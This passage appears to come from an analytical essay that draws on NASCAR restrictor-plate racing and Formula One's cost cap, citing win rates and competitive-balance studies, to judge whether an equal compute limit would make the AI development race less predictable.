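| Measure | All tracks | Short tracks | Restrictor-plate tracks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked driver wins | 15.7% | 21.1% | 8.9% |
| Top-ranked driver's average finish | 10.8 | 9.1 | 15.8 |
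| Winner's average ranking before the race | 6.6 | 5.5 | 9.0 |

The favourite wins a little more than half as often at plate tracks as overall. That is still more than three times the 2.5% chance each driver would have if the winner were drawn at random from a field of about 40 cars.

The plates probably explain only part of the difference. The figures include 13 seasons before NASCAR introduced the plates, and Daytona and Talladega were unusual tracks anyway. A comparison of the same tracks before and after 1988 would be more convincing. According to NASCAR, the driver with the best performance rating in a race has won it 56.2% of the time since 2005, but only 43.6% of the time at Daytona and 41.0% at Talladega. However, the rate was also just 41.2% at Indianapolis, where these races don't use plates.

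Restrictor plates shrink the leader's edge, and they plausibly also increase the role of luck. Cars with nearly the same power run close together in a large pack, so one driver's mistake can take out many others.

Individual races became harder to predict, but some drivers and teams still had a lasting edge over many races. Some drivers were much better than others at drafting, which means following closely behind another car in a pack to gain speed. Paine, in *The Kings Of Restrictor Plate-Racing*, ranks Dale Earnhardt far ahead of all other drivers at these tracks, including on a measure that tries to adjust for the quality of the car. A race preview, *Talladega* (2007), credits two teams, Hendrick Motorsports and Dale Earnhardt Inc., with winning 18 of the previous 24 plate races.

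An equal compute limit would probably add less randomness to an AI race than an equal limit on engine power adds to a car race. Training compute matters a great deal in AI, as engine power does on fast tracks, but one developer's failed run doesn't wreck its rivals' models the way a crash can wreck other cars.

### Formula One's cost cap

Formula One has limited team spending since 2021. The FIA's *2021 Formula 1 Financial Regulations* (2020) list competitive balance among the aims of the cap. The cap covers only certain costs, and teams can divide the money as they like. The limit was $145 million in 2021, $140 million in 2022 and $135 million in 2023, according to Motorsport Week. Barretto's *What is the F1 cost cap and why has it gone up?* (2026) reports that it rose to $215 million in 2026.

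It isn't clear how many teams spend right up to the cap. Formula One History's *F1 Cost Cap* reports that all ten teams stayed within the limits in 2024, but they could have spent much less than the limits allowed. The FIA had earlier penalised Red Bull for overspending, so the cap was evidently tight for at least one leading team.

Teams have become closer in speed, but the results haven't clearly become less predictable. Foghsgaard and Nymand (2024), in *The Impact of Financial Regulations on Competitive Balance*, examined races from 1998 to 2023 and found no evidence that the cap had increased competition within races, within seasons or between seasons. New technical rules arrived in 2022, a year after the cap, so their effects are hard to separate.

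*Ranking-based competitive balance measures in Formula One* (Petróczy and Csató, 2026) covers a longer period, comparing the starting and finishing order in 1,125 races from 1950 to 2024. Each race's score is the share of all driver pairs that swapped order between start and finish. With 20 drivers there are 190 pairs, so a race in which 57 of them swap scores 0.3. Higher scores mean that the starting order was a worse guide to the result.

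By this measure, races have been less competitive in the past two decades than ever before. Petróczy and Csató found three lasting changes in the trend, the latest around 1992, and none when the cap began in 2021. Their main test could not have detected a change that recent, because it required each period to last at least 11 years. They also found no change in 2021 with a version that allowed much shorter periods, but four seasons under the cap are very little evidence.

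Petróczy and Csató also cite a comparison of lap times in 2021 and 2022, in which the slowest drivers got faster and the fastest got slower. Yet in 2023 Red Bull won 21 of the 22 races. A smaller gap in speed doesn't necessarily make the winner harder to predict, because the effect of luck can shrink too. Petróczy and Csató think the long decline in technical failures has made races steadier. If a leader's edge halves but the effect of luck falls by two-thirds, then by the luck formula the leader's chance of beating one rival rises from 76% to 86%.

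The same could happen under a compute limit. Developers that repeat training runs of the same size year after year would probably learn to avoid expensive failures, and a smaller edge could then be enough to win consistently.

The cap has also made it harder for struggling teams to catch up. *F1's cost cap makes fightbacks more "painful", says FIA* explains that big spenders can no longer pull away by spending more, but teams have less room to correct a mistake. Nikolas Tombazis, the FIA official in charge of single-seater racing, made a similar point to Motorsport Week. A team that starts with a bad design may therefore stay behind longer than it would without a cap.

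A cap on all research compute would have much the same effect on an AI developer that had chosen a poor method, because the experiments needed to find a better one would also count toward the cap.
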